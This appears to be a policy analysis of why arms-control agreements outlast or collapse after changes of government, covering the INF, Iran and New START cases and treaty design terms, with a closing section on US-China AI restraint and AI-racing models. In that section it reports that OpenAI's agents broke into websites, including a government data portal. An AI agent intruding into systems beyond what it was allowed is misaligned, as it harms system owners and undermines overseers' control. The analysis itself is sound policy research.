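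A third power changes the payoffs of a treaty between two states even if neither has changed its view of the other. Mutual restraint still spares them a race with each other, but it leaves each weaker against the third power, so R, the value of mutual restraint, falls. If R falls below P, the value of open competition, both states may want to leave even though each would have kept its promise. It is hard to tell whether this had happened by 2019, because Russia's apparent cheating had already removed most of what the United States gained from the treaty.

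### The Iran nuclear deal

Political change helped create the Iran nuclear deal as well as end it. Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidential election in 2013, and the negotiations that followed are one of Vaynman's cases. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme and accept extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. Ali Khamenei remained supreme leader throughout, so Iran changed its president and negotiators but not its regime.

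Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits, and no new technology or rising power had made the deal obsolete. Trump's government objected that some of the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad, but Obama's government had known all this when it agreed to the deal. The new president's preferences therefore explain the end of this agreement better than they explain the end of any of the others.

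After the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal, Iran stayed within the limits for a year while European governments tried to preserve some of the economic benefits. It then exceeded the limits in stages. This response resembles a forgiving tit for tat more than grim trigger, but it didn't bring the United States back into the deal.

Cooperation did not recover after Joe Biden replaced Trump in January 2021, although it should have if foreign governments punish leaders and not countries. Biden wanted to return to the nuclear deal with Iran, and talks began that spring, but they failed. Biden had not broken the deal himself, but that was not enough for Iran, whose negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again. Biden's officials could not give one.

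An invented example shows how this can prevent an agreement that both current governments want. Suppose Iran loses 6 points at the start by dismantling its equipment, then gains a point a year for as long as the agreement lasts. At δ = 0.9, the gains from a permanent agreement are worth 10 points. If an American election every four years has a 50% chance of producing a president who leaves the agreement, the gains from an agreement made just after an election are worth only about 5.1 points. That is less than the 6 points Iran would lose, so it refuses, even though it believes the current president.

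By 2021, Iran had also learned to operate better centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and could not unlearn this. It elected a more hard-line president that summer. Distrust of the next American government therefore only partly explains the failure. By November 2026, the two countries were in what *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) calls a frozen war, with rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz.

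The exit may also have harmed other negotiations. Brooks writes that Russians could cite it as a reason to doubt that an agreement would outlast the administration that signed it. According to Brooks, they could also cite promises that American governments had made at nuclear conferences and their successors had ignored.

### New START

Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. The treaty allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 18 inspections of the other's sites a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms*, 2026). Brooks reported in 2020 that Russia had so far complied with the treaty, although it was violating several other agreements.

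A change of government initially kept the treaty in force. It was due to expire in February 2021, and John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, had said in 2019 that an extension was unlikely because the treaty did not cover short-range nuclear weapons. Brooks also expected it to lapse without a replacement. Biden took office two weeks before the deadline and agreed with Putin to extend it for five years, the longest extension the treaty allowed.

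Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. He and Biden drew on the same supporting coalitions as the presidents who had signed the treaty, since Biden had been Obama's vice-president and Medvedev had been Putin's chosen stand-in. Biden and Putin had also extended the treaty themselves in 2021, so leadership turnover cannot explain this breakdown.

The obvious change was Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the American support for Ukraine that followed. According to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), Putin said the two countries had signed earlier treaties in a climate of trust that no longer existed. He also accused NATO of wanting to reach Russia's nuclear sites. Ukrainian drones had struck Russian bomber bases two months earlier, so American inspectors may have seemed more dangerous to Russia than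 before. If that fear was real and not just a pretext, it fits the argument that states reject inspections that might help an enemy attack them.

Russia said that it would stay within the numerical limits anyway. It had already been refusing to resume inspections, which had stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and the American government declared this refusal a violation in January 2023. Neither side is known to have built far beyond the limits in the treaty's last three years, even though both knew when it would expire. The simplest theory of repeated dealings with a known last round predicts that restraint would have unravelled well before then. Restraint probably lasted because Russia and the United States expected to remain rivals after the treaty.

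When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Trump was back in office, and his government considered it obsolete because it left out China. RTVE cites estimates that China had between 100 and 200 warheads in 2006 and more than 600 in 2026. That is still far fewer than Russia or the United States has, but American planners have to consider fighting Russia and China at the same time. China's rise is a much better explanation for Washington's unwillingness to continue the limits than for Moscow's suspension of the treaty in 2023.

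### Would a new leader make a difference?

Before the treaty expired, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked American and European experts to discuss six imagined futures for Europe after the war in Ukraine. In its April 2025 report, *Game On*, Williams, Adamopoulos and Murphy conclude that arms control is "personality agnostic", meaning that a new Russian leader would not necessarily bring a breakthrough in the short term.

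In one of six scenarios, Putin falls ill and dies in the autumn of 2025 without a clear successor. Russian decision-making stalls for months while Ukraine regains ground. The new leaders might want limits on nuclear weapons so they could spend more on the economy, or they might take a hard line to secure support inside the Kremlin. The participants thought both were equally possible, and this was perhaps the most uncertain scenario. When discussing the other scenarios, experts had repeatedly said that arms control would be impossible while Putin was in power.

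This exercise records informed opinion about an event that has not happened, so it is weaker evidence than the history of actual successions. Its conclusion is also narrower than the phrase suggests, because a change of leadership that brought no breakthrough in its first months could still matter later. Gorbachev took nearly three years to reach the INF Treaty. Vaynman would expect the uncertainty in this scenario to make an agreement more likely on average, even if nobody could tell what the new leaders wanted. The CSIS experts treated the same uncertainty mainly as a reason for caution. Both could be right if a succession opens an opportunity that governments usually miss.

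A government can also be unpredictable without a change of leader. CSIS's *Russian Inconsistency on Arms Control Is an Opportunity for Europe* counts at least five changes in Russia's position between Trump's return in January 2025 and late April. Russian officials called for talks as soon as possible, then played down the prospects, then called talks crucial, then dismissed them and finally said they were ready. These were statements, not changes in Russia's forces, but they show why a foreign government might struggle to learn much from a new leader taking office.

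### American-Russian talks in late 2026

In the months before New START expired, Putin offered to keep its central limits for another year, without inspections or agreed definitions. Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and said he wanted a new one. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discuss a report that American envoys had reached a handshake deal with Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. They doubt the deal would restrain either country, because each could put more warheads on existing missiles and, without a treaty, decide for itself what counted as a deployed weapon.

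It is unclear whether the handshake deal ever took effect. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reports that the expiry left the two countries without treaty limits, tacit understandings or negotiations for the first time since the 1970s. By its account, the United States showed no interest in Putin's offer because it did not want to limit its arsenal while China was expanding its own. Some Cold War agreements on avoiding accidents remain, but they don't limit the number of weapons.

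In October 2026, Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that American and Russian officials were discussing arms control only occasionally, on the margins of international meetings. He saw no basis for resuming a proper dialogue (Миронов, 2026, *В МИД не видят возможности для возобновления диалога с США о стратстабильности*).

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The three leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the declaration contains no limits, timetable or means of verification. Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump did not rule out mutual inspections of all three arsenals, while Xi called for a complete ban on nuclear weapons.

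The next day, Ryabkov called the declaration a possible starting point but told Interfax, in *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*, that there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well. Russia also insists that any discussion of nuclear risks must cover everything that affects the strategic balance, including new military technologies. That would make an agreement broader and probably harder to reach.

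Chinese officials object that the United States and Russia should reduce their much larger arsenals first. American and Chinese officials held talks in November 2023, but China later suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with an agreement among the three countries to announce missile launches in advance. Russia already has such agreements with both of the others. A more ambitious agreement would keep all three below New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would give up little by agreeing, since it is unlikely to reach that limit even if it loads every launcher it has, but without inspections the others might not trust it to stay below the limit.

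Adding China would deal with the main American objection to New START, but it would also make cheating harder to punish. When only two states are involved, a state that responds to cheating by building more missiles threatens only the state that cheated. If China exceeded a three-way limit and the United States responded with more missiles, those missiles would threaten Russia too. Russia might then build more as well, although neither it nor the United States had broken the agreement first.

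## Terms that help an agreement outlast a government

Negotiators can decide who has to approve an agreement, how long it runs, how a government may leave it and what each side must destroy. They can't choose who will govern either country in ten years, but each of these terms changes what a later government would gain by leaving, or how soon it would gain it.

### The cost of leaving

Suppose a hostile successor would gain d in every round by ending the agreement, where d is now a payoff and not a chance of detection. That stream of gains is worth d/(1 − δ). If leaving also brings a one-off loss of X, the successor stays when

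X ≥ d / (1 − δ).

For example, a new government's supporters might value mutual restraint at 3 a round but an open race at 3.5, because many of them build weapons. Then d is 0.5, and at δ = 0.9 the exit cost must be at least 5. A more patient successor is harder to keep in the agreement. At δ = 0.95, the exit cost must be at least 10. A leader who counts only the next four years gains 1.7 by leaving at δ = 0.9, so a much smaller exit cost is enough.

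In the earlier conditions, an exit cost lowers μ or h, the chance that a hostile successor ends cooperation. Suppose half of all elections produce a government that would like to leave, and these governments' gains from leaving are spread evenly between 0 and 1 a round. An exit cost of 5 keeps the half of them whose gain is below 0.5 in the agreement. The chance that an election ends the agreement then falls from 50% to 25%.

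Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, describes how states use withdrawal clauses, sunset clauses and an agreement's legal status to set how hard it is to leave. They can also tie the agreement to other things they want. Leeds and Savun found that states were less likely to break alliances tied to other matters, which is some evidence that such ties help agreements last, at least between allies.

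Between rivals, a penalty for leaving an agreement falls at once on a government that withdraws openly, but one that stays and builds in secret avoids it until it is caught. Raising the penalty without improving the monitoring may therefore replace announced withdrawals with hidden breaches, which are worse for the other side because it keeps observing the limits.

Terms meant to discourage countries from leaving a treaty can fail to do so. Many investment treaties have a sunset clause that protects existing foreign investments after a country leaves, typically for ten to twenty years (Helfer 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*). Negotiators meant these clauses to bind countries that needed foreign capital. Wu (2024), in *Strategized Exit*, examined 473 investment treaties across 112 countries and argues that a long sunset period may instead benefit a host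 country whose reputation has improved. Presumably such a country can leave without alarming its existing investors. An arms treaty could keep inspectors in place for some years after a withdrawal, which would help the side that stayed but might not discourage anyone from leaving.

### Winning over the legislature

An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which usually means winning over part of the opposition. If the opposition later takes power, some of its senior members will already have supported the treaty, so h should be lower.

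How hard this is depends on who is president. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, model politicians who value military spending according to

(1 − m) + g·m/(m + f).

Here m is the share of the country's resources that goes to its military, f is the same share for the rival, and g is how much the politician cares about the rivalry compared with everything else the money could buy. Hawks have a higher g than doves.

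Suppose the rival spends 16%. A politician with g = 1 then wants to spend 24%, and one with g = 0.64 wants to spend 16%. If the country now spends 24%, the first politician would cut spending only if the rival cut too. If that politician is president and signs a treaty, senators can infer that the rival will probably comply. The second politician would like to cut spending by a third whatever the rival does, so senators would learn little from that politician's signature as president.

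A dovish president can reassure other senators about a treaty by winning the support of a hawkish senator who understands the subject. In return, the president usually agrees to weapons that the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators can trust the endorsement even though they know about this concession, because a hawkish expert would have demanded far more to support an unsafe treaty. Kreps and colleagues, who compare two pairs of treaties, call the concession a ratification premium.

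| Treaty | President | What the president gave | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | A new submarine and bomber, which his government wanted anyway | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | A rise in defence spending of about 4%, more than he wanted | Withdrawn before a vote |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT), 2002 | Bush, Republican | Very little | Unanimous approval |
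| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear forces | 71–26 |

Carter came close to winning Senate approval of SALT II. He needed the endorsement of Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat, who was reportedly leaning towards approval when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. To win support for New START, Obama bargained with the Republican senator Jon Kyl, first offering $80 billion for nuclear weapons modernization and then raising the figure after Republicans gained seats in the 2010 elections. Kyl still refused to support the treaty, and Obama had to find another Republican, Bob Corker.

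The second pair is more convincing because SORT and New START had similar terms, yet all the Republicans who voted supported SORT and only 32% supported New START. By the New START vote, however, Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, and Republicans had partisan reasons to deny Obama a success. Partisanship has the same effect as hawkishness in the model, so these cases can't be used to tell the two apart. Across all the American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties since 1945, Republican and Democratic rates of ratification do not differ significantly.

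A foreign government might still prefer to sign with a hawk, who will probably have to agree to fewer new weapons at home to get the treaty approved. But a large majority is a poor guide to how long a treaty will last. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, and a later president from Nixon's own party withdrew from it. The United States and the Soviet Union largely observed SALT II even though it was never ratified.

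Part of the reason is that American presidents have left arms treaties without a Senate vote. Legislatures in other countries often have more power over withdrawal. Helfer counts 39 countries whose constitutions require legislative approval for leaving at least some treaties. This requirement directly raises X for a hostile successor, whereas the Senate's two-thirds rule mainly makes treaties harder to join.

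Demanding ratification can also prevent any deal. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) finds it hard to imagine an arms control agreement that no significant faction in Congress would oppose. According to Kreps and colleagues, polarization increases the concessions presidents must make to win ratification, especially if they are Democrats, and gives Democratic presidents a reason to avoid the Senate altogether.

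### Treaties and weaker promises

A president who wants to avoid the two-thirds Senate vote can make an executive agreement. Some kinds need simple majorities in both houses of Congress, and others need no vote. Nixon used the first kind for the half of SALT I that limited missiles. The House approved it by 329 votes to 7. International law treats executive agreements as being as binding as treaties. Governments can also make political promises that are not legally binding, as they did with the Iran nuclear deal and the parallel withdrawals of short-range weapons in 1991.

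In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko followed 7,966 American treaties and executive agreements listed as in force between 1982 and 2012. Treaties stayed on the list significantly longer than executive agreements, even after he accounted for other influences such as subject. He attributes this to the political difficulty of getting a treaty through the Senate, which only a president who is serious about the promise will take on.

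Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko ignores how long each agreement was supposed to last. Most agreements have an end date, and executive agreements are far more likely to have one than treaties are. When the United States and Taiwan made four successive food agreements in about a decade, Nyarko's method counted each expiry as a failure, although the cooperation continued. But some permanent treaties survive because they are so vague that they require very little.

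This objection is serious because Nyarko's evidence doesn't show whether an agreement collapsed or ended after achieving its purpose. But the objection doesn't prove that executive agreements are equally durable.

A government can leave an informal understanding with almost no penalty, so such understandings suit cases where a successor would gain little by leaving. Their other weakness is vagueness. If two governments never wrote down what counts as a deployed weapon, false alarms are more likely, because one may see a breach where the other sees none.

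### Governments that bind their own successors

A government that signs an agreement may want to limit what its successors can do. Mattes (2012), in *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment*, looked for this in alliances from 1945 to 2003. A defence pact commits future leaders to close military cooperation with an ally, while a consultation pact leaves them more freedom to decide. The data supported Mattes's expectation that governments would choose a defence pact more often when their likely successors disagreed with them about the alliance, when they thought they would soon lose power, and when the disadvantages of binding future leaders were not too great.

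An invented example shows how the three conditions work together. A government gains 1 a year from an agreement, in or out of office, and faces an election in a year. If it loses, its successor will suspend the agreement for a four-year term. At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the government would lose benefits worth 3.1 today. If tighter terms would prevent the suspension but limit the government's freedom, a loss it values at 1, they are worth having once its chance of losing the election exceeds about 32%. If the opposition also likes the agreement, the government has no suspension to insure against.

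The result concerns which pacts governments chose, so it isn't evidence that the stronger pacts held better. It also gives foreign negotiators reason to be a little wary when an unpopular government is keen on tight terms, because that government may expect its successor to want to leave the pact.

Harstad and Kessler (2024) reach a related conclusion in a model of environmental treaties. Politicians in the model want future policy to be sustainable but are tempted to raise consumption while in office, so a treaty helps them restrain themselves. More countries sign when politics is unstable and polarized, especially if the environmental damage mostly stays inside each country. That last condition fits weapons badly, since the main reason to limit them is their effect on other countries.

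### Notice periods

The ABM and INF treaties required a government to give six months' notice before leaving, and New START required three. Notice gives the other side more time to respond, so it lowers q, the chance that a breakout produces a decisive lead. It also delays the successor's gain from leaving, so with n rounds of notice, the loss that leaving must impose to keep the successor in the agreement falls to δⁿd/(1 − δ).

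The effect is larger for a leader who thinks only about a four-year term. With d at 0.5, leaving at once is worth 1.7, while three years' notice would leave only one year of gains, worth about 0.4 today.

The Paris climate agreement shows how much the timing of exit rules can matter. It barred any exit in its first three years and then required a year's notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. The country rejoined 107 days later. When Trump ordered a second withdrawal in 2025, the three-year bar had expired, so only the year's notice applied.

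Helfer points out that a government can normally cancel its notice of withdrawal from a treaty before the notice takes effect. If the notice period runs past an election, a new government can therefore keep the country in the treaty without negotiating its return. Helfer also cites findings that treaties tend to have longer notice periods when members are tempted to cheat, and longer bars on early exit when the worry is that a government will later want something different. So negotiators seem to take these clauses seriously, but the findings don't measure how well the clauses work.

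A long notice period for withdrawal may also attract members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the argument that a state joins more readily if it knows that it can leave and that the others can't leave suddenly.

But a notice period restrains only governments that respect it. North Korea gave the required three months' notice of leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, then suspended its withdrawal with one day to go. In 2003 it announced that it was leaving the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice in 1993. A government planning a breakout can also use the notice period to prepare, so the other side has to be ready to do the same.

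### Expiry dates and elections

A fixed term shortens the period over which a successor gains by leaving early. With n rounds left to run, the gain is d(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ). If d is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, the gain is 5 for a permanent agreement, 1.7 for one with four years left and 0.5 for one with a year left. A government hostile to the agreement may find it easier to let it expire than to cause a dispute by leaving early.

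Most agreements in a random sample of 234 that Koremenos describes in *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016) have an end date, including over 80% of those on economic matters. Koremenos argues that states that can't predict who will benefit later often won't sign without one. In the 1962 coffee agreement, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas, while African producers expected to grow and wanted flexibility. A short agreement settled the dispute by letting them renegotiate the quotas, which they did three times. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in 1983. Limits on a fast-changing technology raise the same difficulty, because permanent limits could become unacceptable to one side within a few years.

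The drawback of a fixed term is that a government can leave at expiry by doing nothing. A lapse can also do damage when both sides want to continue. When START I expired in December 2009, American inspectors lost access to Russian nuclear bases for more than a year, until New START came into force.

Negotiators can reduce this risk through their choice of renewal date. In the earlier example with elections every four rounds, the agreement is worth most early in a term, which favours renewing it then. But a new leader may want to look tough in the first months, and officials may not yet be in place, so the second year looks like a reasonable compromise. In a country with four-year terms, a treaty lasting four or eight years would always come up for renewal in that year, while a five-year treaty would come up a year later in the cycle each time. The agreement could also renew automatically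 unless a government objects, so that a hostile successor would have to act openly. These suggestions rest on argument, since the coffee quotas are evidence only for the value of renegotiation.

### Steps that are slow to undo

If a successor needs n years to rebuild what its predecessor destroyed, its gains start n years late. This has the same effect as a notice period, except that the successor can't avoid the delay by ignoring the treaty. The expense of rebuilding adds to X. Inspectors also have longer to notice the work, so a lower chance of detection per round is enough.

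A little evidence supports the delay. After leaving the INF Treaty, the United States took about five years to deploy a new launcher overseas for the missiles the treaty had banned. However, Russia apparently developed a new missile of this kind while it was still a member, even though it had destroyed its old ones.

The same feature makes it harder to win domestic support for agreements. Bush's officials defended SORT in the Senate partly because it let the United States reassemble missiles if circumstances changed. Kreps and colleagues write that New START also did not require either side to eliminate weapons. American senators could see stored weapons as insurance against Russian cheating, but to a Russian planner they were weapons the next American president could use.

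Irreversible steps are also risky for whoever takes them first. In the earlier example, each American election had a 50% chance of ending the agreement, so the agreement was worth only about 5.1 points to Iran. Iran therefore refused to dismantle its equipment, which would have lost it 6. Suppose Iran dismantles half at the start and the other half after the next election, if the agreement survives. It loses 3 points now and expects to lose about 1 more later, in today's terms. The total of about 4 is less than the agreement is worth to Iran, so it accepts. A hostile successor in Washington could still leave after Iran had given up the first half, and the United States gets less at first because Iran stays closer to a weapon until it dismantles the rest.

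### Inspectors who stay when governments change

The bargain between leaders with overlapping terms fails if newcomers don't know what happened before they took office. A permanent inspection body can give them that history independently of the previous government. It also exposes breaches sooner and can resolve some false alarms before anyone retaliates. For example, American and Soviet officials began meeting in a Standing Consultative Commission in 1973 to discuss suspected violations in private, and continued to do so under presidents of both parties.

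In Koremenos's sample, 63% of disarmament agreements give an intergovernmental organisation a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. The difference may exist only because states create inspectorates where they most fear cheating. It is not evidence that agreements with inspectorates survive more changes of government.

A reliable inspection record helps a new leader who is unsure whether the other side has complied, but it doesn't persuade one who dislikes the terms to stay in the agreement, as Trump's exit from the Iran deal showed. Inspectors may also learn things that a state has good reason to hide, and a hostile government can expel them.

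### Harder exits and harder bargains

Fearon argues that long agreements are harder to reach. His argument applies equally to agreements that are hard to leave, because their initial terms matter more. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a gain of 1 a year from better terms is worth 10 if the agreement lasts forever but only 3.9 if it lasts five years.

Making an agreement hard to leave also causes trouble when technology changes in a way that favours one side. A state that could now gain a great deal from a banned weapon has to choose between accepting the heavy losses that come with leaving and cheating, and the other side has no reason to release it without large concessions. If both governments come to prefer new terms, they can replace the agreement by consent, however hard it is for either to leave alone.

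A rising state is especially likely to resist terms that make an agreement hard to leave, because it expects to deserve better terms later. Meyer analyses what states concede to reach agreement with such a state, and uses the difficulty of leaving to explain why weak agreements often develop into more constraining ones. Two rivals could follow that path by signing a short agreement that is easy to leave, then lengthening the notice period and destroying more equipment at each renewal. In the first few years, the agreement would depend mostly on both governments still wanting it, so it would offer little protection against a hostile successor.

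## Restraint on advanced AI between the United States and China

### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. By one official's account, they have also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither country has promised to limit how fast it develops AI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a channel for AI incident alerts to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. By the end of that week, when Xi Jinping finished a state visit to Washington, the two governments had agreed on the channel and on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with a round due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S.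 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it remains unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

The channel could help with false alarms. The American company OpenAI admitted that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who worries that if agents got into Chinese or American infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it wasn't a deliberate attack.

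The two governments have held at least one session of the dialogue. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said the first session took place during trade talks just before the summit. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it and that the next would be on 27 November. It is unclear whether that second meeting happened. The two governments had also held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden, but they held no second round before he left office, and his successor's government started again in a different forum.

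Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in the same interview he also described the agreement as covering any "major military operation". The second version is much weaker, because it could let a machine choose targets in a small operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included the agreement. According to RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account does mention keeping AI systems "under human control", but that phrase doesn't single out military decisions.

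A promise like this is hard to check, because a weapon looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved its target. Each government has its own reasons to keep control of its forces, which makes the promise easier to keep, but there is also a temptation to break it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can decide faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

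In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. Biden left office two months later. Neither government is known to have withdrawn the statement, but no treaty or way to verify compliance is known to have followed. Because the statement requires little of either government, it is weak evidence that a limit on AI development would last.

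### How American AI policy has changed

Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required AI developers to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In May, his officials announced they would scrap a Biden rule on worldwide exports of AI chips before it took effect.

Chip policy has also changed several times under Trump himself. His government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them in July and approved the more powerful H200 in December. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department again restricted China's access to chips, including access through computing power rented in overseas data centres. Chinese officials therefore have reason to doubt American promises even when they expect no change of president.

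The next reversal could favour restraint, since a Democratic successor might be keener on an agreement than Trump, who has said that he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. VOA also quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, though she speaks only for herself. However, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

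### When a pause serves each state's own interest

A treaty would be easier to keep if each government wanted to pause for its own reasons. In their May 2026 model, Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to seem to governments for each to want a pause. They rate a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning the race safely, so one rated 2 is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but in the model, winning by racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

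Their formulas give these results for a winner-take-all race that the more capable state is fairly sure to win.

| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Leader keeps to a joint pause if catastrophe is at least | Trailing state keeps to it if catastrophe is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 3.1 |

The threshold for pausing is how bad a state must think a catastrophe would be, relative to how good winning would be, before it prefers to pause. It is close to zero for a clear leader, which gives up almost nothing by pausing. For two equal states, the threshold is 1.6 if the winner takes everything, but it falls to 0.8 if the loser still gets 0.3 when the race ends without a catastrophe. Pausing while the other side races is much harder to justify. In the winner-takes-all race, either of two equal states would do so only if it thought a catastrophe was about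 8.9 times as bad as winning is good.

A new president could end a joint pause without any change in the technology. In the model, if the old government rated the harm of a catastrophe at 2 and the new one rates it at 1, two evenly matched states go from a stable pause to a race. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, and one of their examples is Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but they don't mention that Trump revoked it. The polls they cite are better evidence for their claim. In one, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. However, voters' worries don't always become policy. The model also has only one round, so neither state can respond to what the other does.

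### Racing ahead of safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two AI developers who can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety work, which includes research and the institutions needed to manage AI, advances at a steady speed g, slower than the developers' top speed of 1. There is no risk while the more capable of their AIs stays within what safety work can handle. Beyond that threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both developers' profits.

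The developers can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing exactly as fast as safety work does. Racing raises a developer's own profits at a rate α, and a rival's racing lowers them at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on the hazard, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes once AI has passed the threshold. If the hazard grows as AI gets further ahead, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with a single rate under which racing is worth the same.

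The last column below uses invented figures, with α at 40% a year, β at 30% and safety work advancing at half of top speed.

| Hazard | What is stable | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 5% a year |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 5% to 20% |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 20% |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both developers get if they both race instead of both pacing. If the hazard is below this limit, the pair is better off racing. The upper limit is the growth that a leading developer gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. The rival's progress hurts the leader either way, so the leader slows down only when the hazard is greater than this loss. When the hazard is between the two limits, both developers would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. The threat of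 an endless race can keep both of them pacing, as in a grim trigger strategy.

Even when the hazard is high, the leader may not slow down to let safety work catch up. If AI is already far ahead, catching up would take so long that the leader prefers to keep racing.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a developer can race in secret for a while. Fudenberg and Koh find that this secrecy matters only in a middle range of hazard, because developers race below that range and pace above it regardless. Within the range, pacing survives only if rivals see new capabilities soon enough. With the invented figures and a discount rate of 20% a year, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about five months at a hazard of 6%, 2.4 years at 10% and 5.9 years at 15%. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models could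 shorten the delay.

The model is about profit-seeking firms. A footnote says only that the results might also apply to the United States and China. A government that considers the risk to its citizens' lives as well as lost profits would find pacing easier to accept, but it may also value a military lead in ways that the model's profits don't include.

### People in a repeated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in a race like this. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it by 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The company that got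 furthest won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in every round. Two Unsafe players got 2 points each, compared with 1 each for two Safe players. But a player who won or tied faced a private risk of losing everything. The probability rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

The experiment supported neither of the two hypotheses registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The main findings come from later, exploratory analysis. Most clearly, people tended to answer Unsafe with Unsafe. Among people who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by 80 to 90%. People who opened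 with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. People who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe after both sides had played Safe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Each choice also depended on everything that had happened before it, so the figures don't isolate the effect of a single move.

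The payoffs encouraged small breaches. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. A player who chose Unsafe once against a partner who always chose Safe would win the whole prize and expect about 99 points, even in the riskiest version. These payoffs resemble a contest for a decisive lead more than a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A disaster in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, so the results show how people respond to a rival's speed but not whether a danger to everyone would restrain them.

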